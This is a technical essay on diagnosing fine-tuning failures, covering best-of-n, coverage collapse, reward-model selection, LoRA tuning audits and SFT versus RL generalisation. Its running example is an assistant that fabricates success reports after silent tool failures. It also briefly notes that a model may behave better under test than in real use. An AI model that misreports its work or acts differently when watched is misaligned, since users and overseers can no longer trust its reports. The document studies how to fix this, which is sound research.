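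A trained model that succeeds where best-of-n failed may have applied something it learned on other prompts, or training may have raised a success rate that was too low for n samples to reveal. For example, 256 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of about 1%, and training could have raised that rate to 30% without the model discovering anything new.

### Why success among many samples may not carry over

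When best-of-n succeeds, the starting model can produce the behaviour. But there may be no setting of the adapter that makes it do so reliably in a single sample, because the selector may supply information that the model lacks.

The earlier example of an adapter that cannot distinguish silent failures from successful calls shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the model reports 10% of normal-looking outputs as failures, whether or not the call worked. Among 64 samples, at least one gives the right verdict 99.9% of the time for a silent failure and practically every time for a successful call. A selector with access to the server logs would therefore make the system look almost perfect, even though the adapter still reports failure at the same rate for both kinds of call.

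The company can test how much carries over by training the same adapter on the responses that best-of-n selected. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, did this with three models on two multiple-choice tests of logical reasoning. For each training problem, they took the model's most likely answer and eight random samples. They trained a LoRA adapter only on problems where the most likely answer was wrong but at least one sample was right.

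On new problems, the single-answer accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 50.3% to 62.6% on one test and from 55.4% to 70.7% on the other. Mistral-7B gained about 5 points on each. One answer from these trained models was about as accurate as the best of two to four from the original models, so training kept part of the benefit of sampling. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.3 points, which could be chance. Sampling had corrected its answers on only about 2% of the test problems, so there was little improvement to transfer.

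Some of the rescued answers were probably guesses. With four options, random guessing gets at least one right answer in eight tries 90% of the time. The gains on new problems show that the selected responses weren't all lucky guesses, but failures that took many samples to rescue added no net benefit. A behaviour that appears only once in hundreds of samples is therefore weaker evidence that training can make it reliable. If the adapter trained on selected responses behaves well, the company can also use it as the known-good model in Ng's test.

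### Coverage and the training loss

Best-of-n depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile. If π is a distribution of good responses and π̂ is the model, the profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

where x is a random prompt and y is drawn from π. It gives the share of good responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so low values are better. Suppose good demonstrators use one wording 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the model uses them 45% and 0.1% of the time. The first wording is two times too rare and the second 100 times, so Cov_64 is 10%.

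The paper proves that best-of-n, with n proportional to N, falls short of the good distribution's success rate by an amount of the order of Cov_N. In this sense, a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. The result assumes a selector that correctly marks each response as a success or failure. The definition of coverage is also strict because it counts whole responses. If only the correctness of the final answer matters, a weaker condition on the answer's probability is enough.

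Chen, Huang and colleagues then ask when ordinary next-token training produces good coverage. Their main guarantee assumes that the model class contains the distribution behind the training data, that this distribution gives reasonable probability to successful responses, and that prompts in training and use come from the same source. Under these conditions, coverage can improve with more data even when the training loss over whole responses (the cross-entropy) stays very high. Suppose one in 10,000 responses from the data source is of a particular kind, and the training set contains none of them. A model that gives this kind zero probability has an infinite expected loss, but its coverage misses at most one good response in 10,000.

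Training loss can improve while best-of-n success gets worse. Suppose each prompt has one correct response, and an early checkpoint gives it a probability of 5% on every prompt. A later checkpoint gives it 90% on four-fifths of the prompts and 0.01% on the rest. The average loss falls from 3.0 to 1.9 and single-sample success rises from 5% to 72%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 80%. The gains on most prompts are large enough to lower the average loss, but they barely raise pass@64, which was already 96% on those prompts, and 64 samples now almost always fail on the remaining fifth.

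The same thing happened when the team trained small Transformers to find paths through graphs. The KL divergence from the data distribution kept falling, but coverage got worse late in training. For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-n success better than KL divergence did.

A team that picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may therefore choose a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. The coverage profile can't usually be measured directly, because the probabilities of the data distribution are unknown, so the paper proposes a tournament between checkpoints. The team compares each checkpoint with every other one, measuring the share of held-out responses to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is the largest of these shares, and the team chooses the checkpoint with the lowest score. In the graph experiment, the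 checkpoints chosen this way had higher pass@N than the one with the lowest divergence.

### How training can lose good responses

Best-of-n always samples from the starting model. Reinforcement learning samples from the model being trained, so if good responses become rarer during training, the model has fewer chances to learn from them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*.

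Suppose the assistant fabricates 20% of the time for a reward of 0, gives a vague warning 70% of the time for a reward of 0.9, and reports the failure clearly 10% of the time for a reward of 1. Each response has an adjustable number, which training changes in proportion to the response's probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. After one step at a learning rate of 1, fabrications fall to 16% and vague warnings rise to 74%. The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76, but clear reports fall from 10% to 9.7%. The vague warning's number increases more than the clear report's because vague warnings are more common, so the vague warning takes probability from both of the other responses.

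The loss here is small, but Huang and colleagues construct a case where it is very large. The starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best response. Plain reinforcement learning then makes that response exponentially rare, even as the average reward keeps rising. The number of training steps needed to come within ε of the best possible reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Best-of-16 from the starting model would find the best response at least 94% of the time.

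This result comes entirely from optimisation error. The model has enough capacity, because it has a separate parameter for every response and can represent any distribution over them. Too little data can't be the cause either, because the proof uses exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent the problem. The penalty must be weak for training to approach the best possible reward, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the probability of the good response has fallen almost to zero.

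The theorem shows that collapse can happen but doesn't show how often it happens in real models. To look for it, the company can run best-of-n from several checkpoints as well as from the starting model. If best-of-n finds honest reports for certain prompts with the starting model but not with later checkpoints, the model lost them during training.

### Resetting the reference model

Huang and colleagues show that a strong KL penalty can protect coverage if training periodically replaces the reference model with the latest version of the model. Each round then makes only a small, relatively easy improvement, but the improvements accumulate.

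In the earlier KL penalty example, the best possible model still fabricated 12% of the time. If that model becomes the new reference and training repeats with the same penalty, the best possible model's fabrication rate falls to 1.8%, and to 0.2% after a third round.

Real training only approximates the best model in each round. The paper proves that if the errors are small enough, the average reward after T rounds is within

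β log(2C)/T

of the highest possible, where C is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best response. With C = 50, β = 1 and 100 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.046. Under the same conditions, on at least 79% of prompts, the model in every round produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model did.

The paper also bounds the total number of samples and gradient steps for simplified versions of several common training methods. These bounds grow with C and with powers of 1/ε, not exponentially. They apply fully only to models that adjust weights on fixed features, and they assume each response is a single choice instead of a sequence of tokens. Some developers, including DeepSeek, already reset the reference, but according to the theory, each round should involve more work than the usual one to four gradient steps.

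Resets also remove the fixed limit on how far the model can drift. If the reward slightly favoured fabrication, every round would make fabrication more likely. The company should therefore rule out a faulty reward before it adopts resets.

### When the selector is at fault

Best-of-n can fail even when one of the n responses is correct, because the selector may pick a wrong one. A perfect checker never makes this mistake, so the chance of failure falls exponentially as n grows. If the selector is a reward model, a single correct response may have to outscore dozens of wrong ones to be picked.

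Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores for correct and wrong responses each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and correct responses score one point higher on average, the reward model ranks a correct response above a wrong one 76% of the time. With a 2% success rate, 64 samples contain at least one correct response 73% of the time, but the reward model selects a correct response only about 13% of the time. This is because the 64 samples contain, on average, about 63 wrong responses and 1.3 correct ones, and some of the wrong ones score very high by chance.

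Drawing more samples still helps in this example, though far more slowly than with a perfect checker. It eventually hurts if the scores of wrong responses vary more, since their highest scores then grow faster. If correct and wrong responses have average scores μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, with μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

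n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

With averages of 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A small difference in the spread of wrong responses' scores can therefore decide whether best-of-64 helps. The formula leaves out the success rate and gives only a rough scale, so the company should measure the turning point directly. Yano and colleagues also propose using the scores to estimate when to stop sampling, which doesn't require knowing which responses are correct.

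Whether best-of-n is a good method depends partly on how a team measures success. Huang, Block and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can be suboptimal when the goal is a high average reward and the reward model has a small squared error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure how often the selected response beats another sample, and judge the reward model by how often it ranks pairs correctly. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. With a very large n, it can still select responses that exploit the reward model, so Sriraman and Block propose a version that prevents this by penalising unlikely candidates.

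To diagnose the failure, the company should report best-of-n results on the same samples, first selecting with a reliable checker and then with the reward model, at several values of n. If selecting with the checker yields honest reports but selecting with the reward model does not, the starting model already produces honest reports often enough, and the problem is the reward model. Reinforcement learning with that reward model would probably have gone wrong in a similar way.

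### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more reliable, then a behaviour that best-of-n never finds will need demonstrations or a better starting model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a long dispute over whether it does only that. They compared models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the rewards come from automatic checks of the answers.

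The trained models did better with one sample, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems at n = 128 than its trained version. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions each model could solve. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The starting models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning stayed within the starting model's abilities, whereas imitating a stronger model could extend them.

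Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, found a similar trade-off in programming. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the share of tests a program passed raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success on a set of contest problems from 21.1% to 25.7% with one sample, but lowered it from 54.1% to 51.6% with 128. When the reward required every test to pass, success fell to 9.2% with one sample and 22.7% with 128, so the drop after training depends heavily on the reward. They also derived a training method that directly rewards the best of several samples, which outperformed existing methods for large n.

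A model may learn to solve some new problems even as its pass@n falls, if it loses more problems than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and last epochs, average success on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one sample but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256. They attribute the fall to continued training on problems the model could already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts on average, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. Further practice can't meaningfully raise that figure, but it can make the model's other solutions rarer.

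During ordinary training, some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, though more stopped being solvable. This is fairly weak evidence of new abilities, because a problem with a steady success rate of 0.2% would fail all 256 attempts in 60% of tests and could later seem newly solvable by luck. The team got stronger evidence by updating the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, which raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the starting model's. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to cause the usual decline in pass@256. However, eight failures don't show that a problem was out of reach, so the gain may still have come from making rare solutions more common.

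Papers from 2026 still disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which outputs models tended to produce, but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view, which the long ProRL run also supports. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile them, finding that models rely mostly on features they already had and improve mainly on easy problems. They can learn to solve hard problems, but forget how to solve some easy ones in the process. Pass@n can rise on unfamiliar kinds of task, where models forget little, but on kinds they have been heavily trained on, the forgetting offsets the gain.

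The evidence now favours a limited version of the original claim. Standard training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and often loses rare ones, but different training can reduce or reverse that loss. It is less certain whether any of the gains are abilities the starting model lacked altogether, because no finite number of samples can show that its success rate was zero.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the effect of training depends on the prompt. In its experiments on one model family and two mathematics tests, training helped when the starting model's most common answer was correct, and hurt when a correct answer appeared but was less common. The paper recommends counting the problems that the starting model could solve and the trained one can't. For the company, an average fabrication rate could hide such losses. If honest reports were already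 the most common response to error messages but rare after silent failures, training might improve the first group while making honest reports in the second too rare to find by sampling.

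## Failures blamed on the method that had another cause

Teams usually reject a fine-tuning method after a comparison in which method A fails in one configuration and method B succeeds in another. The gap between the two trained models is the sum of the differences in their approximation, estimation and optimisation errors and in their target mismatch. A team that concludes A could never have produced the behaviour is attributing the whole gap to approximation error.

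Suppose the company replaces its rank-8 adapter with full fine-tuning, and fabrications on held-out failures fall from 12% to 6%. In the earlier breakdown of the 12%, the adapter's approximation error accounted for only 2 points. Full fine-tuning can remove at most those 2 points of approximation error, so at least 4 of the 6 points came from something else, such as a learning rate that suited full fine-tuning better. But the company sees only the two totals, which look like proof that the adapter was too small.

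### What to hold fixed and what to tune

For a fair comparison, both methods should start from the same pretrained model, train on the same examples with the same target outputs, and be evaluated on the same test cases with the same scorer. Each method needs its own search over learning rates, because a shared rate favours whichever method it suits better. The search should be wide enough that the best rate isn't at the edge of the range. Batch size, adapter scaling and training length may also need separate tuning.

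Methods being compared should get equal tuning effort. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. A team that tries ten settings of its new method and one of the old will see the new method lead by about 1.5 points on average, even if the settings make no difference, because the best of ten runs is that far above the average run. To avoid this, the team should choose settings on validation cases, then compare the methods on separate test cases with several random seeds. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, cite simulations in which comparing one run per method led to a false finding of improvement about one time in ten and missed three in four real improvements.

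### An audit of LoRA variants

Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, often reporting large gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked how 64 papers on such variants had tuned their comparisons. Of these, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one varied the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

A retest then compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA. On mathematics problems with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the best results of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Four of the variants also stayed close to LoRA on larger models, with gaps of up to 1.81 points, and the largest gap at any rank was 2.15 points.

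One of those four is PiSSA, which takes the starting values of A and B from the strongest directions of the pretrained weight matrix. This is how it compared with ordinary LoRA on mathematics problems, using Gemma-3-1B and rank 128:

| Learning rate | Ordinary LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.00006 | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.0006 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

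A paper that compared the two methods only at a learning rate of 0.00006 would report a gain of 5 points for PiSSA, and one that used only 0.0011 would report a loss of 4. At their best learning rates, the methods differ by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Both adapters have the same number of trainable weights, so two methods of similar capacity can differ by 5 points when only one has a suitable learning rate.

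Lee and colleagues attribute the different learning rates to the curvature of the loss. If a quadratic loss has curvature λ in its steepest direction, gradient descent diverges at learning rates above 2/λ. In the earlier example with two weights, the steepest curvature was 100, so the limit was 0.02. At the start of training, PiSSA's measured curvature was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B was about ten times lower. The match is looser for the variants OLoRA and LoRA-GA, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a rate only about 18 times lower. The explanation also doesn't cover variants that start from the same values as LoRA and differ only later in training.

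*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives another reason why LoRA-GA favours low learning rates. LoRA-GA chooses starting values that make the first training step resemble that of full fine-tuning, and the resemblance is close only if the step is small.

Some variants may still be useful despite the audit's results. Lee and colleagues tested only models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, and they note that another variant, LoRA-One, kept a lead of about 2% in a broad search by its own developers. Some variants may also preserve more of what the model already knew, which the audit's accuracy tests didn't measure.

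### Three tasks on which full fine-tuning looked better

In 2026, Fireworks AI, a company that sells both LoRA and full fine-tuning, published a set of experiments on the language model Qwen3.5-9B. It tried to explain each lead of full fine-tuning over LoRA by changing the data, the learning rate or the rank. The three tasks were artificial and had automatic checkers:

- In Nexa, the model executes a short program in an invented language and writes out every intermediate state.
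- In placement, it arranges components on a line to shorten the wiring, without breaking any constraint.
- In register allocation, it assigns a program's values to storage slots in a processor, so that no two values in use at the same time share a slot.

On eight-instruction Nexa programs, the share of traces with every step correct was at first 31 percentage points higher for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. A search over learning rates removed this gap. On the full set of 480 test programs, LoRA then got 475 traces right and full fine-tuning got 474.

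Rank made almost no difference on these programs. Adapters of every rank from 1 to 64 got at least 99% of the traces right, which left little room for improvement. A higher rank also gave no consistent benefit on longer programs, which used register positions missing from the training programs. Varying the register positions in training raised accuracy on longer programs by 34 points for full fine-tuning, the method with the most capacity, and by 4 points for LoRA. However, Fireworks AI had not searched again for full fine-tuning's best learning rate on the new data.

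On placement, raising the rank from 32 to 128 changed the result by one point. Adapters of both sizes gave valid answers to all the training prompts that the company sampled, so they could fit the examples but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones. With ten times as many distinct examples and the same number of training steps, LoRA's share of valid answers roughly doubled, and the gap to full fine-tuning halved. A higher learning rate then reduced the gap to 0.33 points, with a 95% interval from −4.33 to +5.00. Rank 32 was evidently enough to get close to full fine-tuning, though this doesn't prove that the methods are equal.

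Register allocation is the one task where a larger adapter clearly helped. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 increased the share of valid answers by 8 points and improved solution quality. Fireworks AI concluded that adapter size was the cause, but noted that it had not run the data and learning-rate checks.

The company raised α in proportion to rank. With that scaling, quadrupling the rank has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate, as described earlier. If both adapters used the same learning rate and it was too low for rank 32, as the default had been on placement, some of the 8 points may have come from faster learning. Training the rank-32 adapter at twice the learning rate would test this.

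Fireworks AI also trained one model on all three tasks. When each task kept its original amount of training, neither full fine-tuning nor a higher rank improved the average score. When the three tasks shared the training budget of one, full fine-tuning scored 11.25 points higher than the rank-32 adapter. A better learning rate for the adapter closed 5.61 points of that gap, and raising the rank to 128 at that learning rate closed another 1.35, leaving a gap of 4.29 points.

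Those 4.29 points remain unexplained, and the figures come from a single seed. Limited capacity is one possible cause. The company had not yet tried rank 256, a separate learning-rate search for each rank, or a separate adapter for each task. It had also not repeated the learning-rate search for full fine-tuning on the mixture, so the gap between the methods at their best could be larger than 4.29 points.

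### Correcting too far

Two studies with repeated runs suggest caution in concluding from results like these that bad tuning explains every case where full fine-tuning does better.

Alderete and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They used an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right as most chat models do. With learning rates from earlier research and 15 seeds for each method, full fine-tuning scored 2.1 to 2.8 points higher than LoRA whenever the models were trained to predict only the label.

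The team then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder. Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset rate, so the usual ten-to-one ratio between the rates was right, but both presets were too high. The high presets had lowered LoRA's score on the validation cases by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. In a new comparison at the tuned rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The 90% interval for the difference was well inside the 2-point margin the team had fixed in advance, so they counted the methods as equivalent.

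The same search was not run on the decoder, so full fine-tuning's lead there could be partly real. Halving LoRA's learning rate improved one decoder set-up by 1.67 points, which suggests that poor tuning accounts for some of the lead. The gap also closed when LoRA was trained to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict. Its accuracy rose by 4.0 points and matched that of full fine-tuning trained the same way. The model gives its verdict first, so the reason could help only during training. A fixed sentence of similar length gave no benefit, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the gain. Part of the gain may still reflect the poorly tuned baseline.

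Better controls can also reveal a performance gap that earlier studies missed. Alderete and colleagues describe a 2022 study of claims that LoRA and similar methods matched full fine-tuning. Many of the original comparisons had used the same data to choose a checkpoint and to report its score. When the study used separate data for each step and ran 10 to 20 seeds, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points below full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

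In the other study, *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026) tested image models that look for man-made objects in sonar pictures of the seabed. They had concluded from single seeds that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only above some model size, but withdrew this after running three seeds. On a score from 0 to 1, full fine-tuning differed from LoRA by −0.001 ± 0.151 on the small model and +0.018 ± 0.060 on the large one. Small adapters had seemed weak in the small model because one seed had an unusually low score.

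These intervals don't show that the methods are equal, since on the small model either method could be ahead by 0.15. With three seeds, the half-width of a 95% interval is about 2.5 times the standard deviation between seeds, compared with about 0.55 times with 15 seeds. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore say only that they could not separate the methods.

The same paper has a more precise test of capacity. Training on the most misleading pieces of seabed had worked no better than training on randomly chosen pieces, possibly because the adapter was too small to use the difference. To test this, the team unfroze four blocks of the model, which raised the trainable weights from 12.6 million to 63 million. The benefit of misleading over random pieces changed by only −0.0005 ± 0.0080, so too little capacity is an unlikely explanation.

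### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

The best-known dispute of this kind is about a training method rather than an adapter. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A navigation task used compass directions in training and left and right in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

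The team gave the model some supervised training, then continued from that checkpoint with either more supervised training or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. Reinforcement learning improved results under the changed rules and supervised training made them worse:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
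| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are for correct steps, not completed routes. Chu and colleagues also tried ten more supervised runs on the image version of the card game, varying the learning rate and which parts of the model were trained. None improved as much as reinforcement learning did. So they had considered poor tuning as a cause, at least on that task, but every supervised run still learned from examples with a single rule.

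Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, changed the examples instead. They first reproduced the failure with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After supervised training with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt gave the commands new names.

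They then asked for numbered commands but accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play Sokoban, but it was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. To correct this, the team gave the four commands random names in each training example. They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning in place of bare answers. The ranges below cover three sets of new names and three kinds of harder puzzle:

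| Training of the Qwen model | Original commands | Renamed commands | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19–64% |
| Answers, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9–53% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28–57% |
| Reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 40–74% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10–36% |

Varying the names fixed the problem with renamed commands but did not help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed worked reasoning. Similarly, in the card game, varying the rules raised Qwen's accuracy from about 24% to 70% when the face cards had new values below 10. When the new values were above 10, accuracy stayed below 10% until the demonstrations included reasoning.

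Lin and colleagues' results are good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can generalise to changed instructions, but weaker evidence that it is as good as reinforcement learning. The reasoning demonstrations came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They list one reinforcement-learning configuration. A Llama model trained with it solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even with the original commands, so that baseline was probably undertrained. They also chose checkpoints by average score on the same tests they reported.

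The comparison also gave varied prompts only to supervised training. The fairest pairing in the table is reinforcement learning against supervised training on reasoning demonstrations with fixed names. In that pairing, reinforcement learning averaged 67% on renamed commands and supervised training 58%, but supervised training did better on harder puzzles. Some of the original difference may therefore be real. Lin and colleagues also used no images, so they did not address another of Chu and colleagues' findings, that after training on routes in New York, reinforcement learning raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while further supervised training lowered it to 11.1%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that use images and also proposes changing the data, by filtering the supervised examples to narrow the gap.

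Stopping too early can also make supervised training look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, only slightly better at coding and science, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the original model at all of them, and its accuracy on one coding test had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. Several scores fell before they rose, so someone who stopped early could have concluded that mathematics training harms other abilities.

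The solutions also mattered. Coding accuracy fell to 20.4% when the team used the same problems with short human-written solutions of uneven quality. Supervised training did better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, with the same problems and number of updates. However, the two methods used different amounts of computation, and Ren and colleagues don't claim that either is better in general.

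The models trained on long solutions generalised more widely, but they also became more willing to answer harmful requests, often after reasoning their way past an initial warning. Training on the same problems without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect.

### When the class is to blame

Sometimes the hypothesis class really is too small. The best evidence for this is an argument that no setting of the trainable weights could produce the behaviour. For example, in one of Tan and colleagues' memorisation experiments, a frozen output layer limited an adapter in a way that no setting of the adapter could have overcome. Few developers will have such an argument about a behaviour like honest reporting, so most have to rely on a pattern across many runs.

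The same experiments also provide convincing evidence of a capacity limit. The tokens were random, so neither missing cases nor a wrong score could explain a failure to store them. Tan and colleagues gave a rank-16 adapter with 197,000 weights three sets of sequences, containing 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits of information. It stored about 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits respectively. A smaller adapter with 38,000 weights levelled off at about 120,000 bits. More data barely raised the amount stored, and the larger adapter had a higher limit, as one would expect if capacity were the cause.

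They also checked that training had nearly finished. Measurements after 16,000 steps were 14% to 34% below those after 256,000 steps, and by the end, doubling the training steps added only 2% to 7%. A team that had stopped at 16,000 steps would have mistaken some of the optimisation error for a limit on capacity.

Ren and colleagues' comparison of model sizes is suggestive but less conclusive. With the same data and training procedure, a model with 14 billion weights improved on almost everything, while one with 1.7 billion improved slightly or got worse, even at mathematics. The team attributes this to the smaller model's weaker capability, meaning its pretraining knowledge as well as its size. But the procedure may have suited only the larger model. The smaller model was still writing very long answers at the end of training, which the team treats as a sign of early learning, so it may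 have needed more training or a different learning rate.

The company could blame the rank-8 adapter only if it kept failing on clean training examples as well as new ones, when measured by a score that favours honesty. The failures should persist across several seeds, after a search for the best learning rate and a much longer run. Larger adapters, each with its own learning-rate search, should then have a lower training loss and fabricate less on the same examples. If only the held-out results improve, the smaller adapter could already fit the examples, and the company should look first at its data and training settings.

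## Combining the tests into an attribution

Each test narrows the possible causes of the assistant's 20% failure rate in real use, but the company doesn't have the resources to run every test at once. Tests that need few resources should generally come first, and so should tests that later tests depend on. For example, a learning-rate search guided by a faulty score will select the wrong learning rate.

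### An order of tests

1. Check the score and the cases. This needs no training. If the training score agrees with the true failure rate, and the rate is the same in real use as on held-out cases, a wrong score and missing cases are both unlikely.
2. Check the fit on the training examples. This also needs no training. If the assistant rarely fails on them, the adapter was large enough to fit those examples and the optimiser succeeded in doing so.
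3. Tune the learning rate. Five rates take five runs, and the company should add a repeat of its current run with a new random seed. If no rate helps, a badly chosen one is an unlikely cause.
4. Run best-of-n from the starting model. With 64 samples for each of 200 prompts, the company has 12,800 responses to score. Success shows that the starting model can produce the behaviour. Sampling may cost less than the learning-rate search, but comparing the samples with a badly tuned assistant reveals little.
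5. Broaden the data. Someone has to collect 2,000 varied examples, plus 2,000 ordinary ones for comparison. If neither set helps, a shortage of examples is less likely.
6. Enlarge the adapter, then the model. Four larger ranks with five learning rates each take 20 runs. If none does better, the adapter's rank is probably not the limit.

If nearly every sampled response in reinforcement learning earns the same reward, the best-of-n test should come before the learning-rate search, because changing the learning rate cannot make up for a missing training signal.

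Checking the score first can prevent a false diagnosis. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions they compared lost about 3 points on commonsense questions, which looked like forgetting. When they asked the same questions in a stricter answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

Even a clear pattern of results leaves some causes open:

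| Result | Causes it supports | Causes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while true failures also rise | A wrong score | Any other fault that the score conceals |
| Few failures on training cases, many on new cases of the same kind | Too few examples | Too many passes through the data |
| Few failures on held-out cases, many in real use | Missing cases | An assistant that behaves better in tests, or an adapter too small for the harder cases |
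| Many failures on training cases, far fewer at a new learning rate | Poor optimisation | Whatever causes the remaining failures |
| Many failures on training cases at every learning rate, but best-of-n succeeds | A strong KL penalty, or rewards too rare to learn from | A small adapter, or a selector with information the assistant lacks |
| Best-of-n and the trained assistant both fail | A starting model that rarely behaves as intended | Too few samples, a poor selector or too little capacity |
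| Varied examples help more than ordinary ones | Missing cases | A small adapter whose errors have moved to other cases |
| A larger adapter fails less on training cases, with both adapters well tuned | Too little capacity | A larger adapter that is merely easier to train |
| No single repair helps | Contradictory labels, a wrong score, or cases that nobody could tell apart | Two faults that need repairing together |

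### Two repairs, tried separately and together

Suppose the early checks leave the company with two suspects: a poor learning rate, and a training set with too few silent failures. It trains the assistant with each repair, with both and with neither, searching for the best learning rate separately on each data set. The failure rates in real use are:

| | Old learning rate | Tuned learning rate |
|---|---|---|
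| Old data | 20% | 15% |
| Broader data | 12% | 6% |

Tuning alone removes 5 points and broader data alone removes 8, which makes 13. Together they remove 14. One possible reason is that a well-tuned run learns more from the new examples. The share of the improvement that each repair receives therefore depends on which one the company counts first:

| Order | Credit to tuning | Credit to broader data |
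|---|---|---|
| Tuning first | 5 points | 9 points |
| Broader data first | 6 points | 8 points |
| Average | 5.5 points | 8.5 points |

The average over orders is called the Shapley value, after a method in game theory for dividing a joint gain. For tuning, it is ½[(20 − 15) + (12 − 6)] = 5.5 points. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to the settings of a training run. It considers every combination of settings, whereas researchers often compare two configurations by switching one setting at a time in a single sequence. Considering every combination also shows whether the settings reinforce each other or overlap.

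Repairs can also overlap, so that their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Xue and colleagues tried two remedies for contradictory training examples on the language model Qwen-7B. Deleting the wrong examples raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and keeping conflicting examples in separate batches raised it by 2.2. Doing both raised it by 2.8 points, less than the sum of 3.7.

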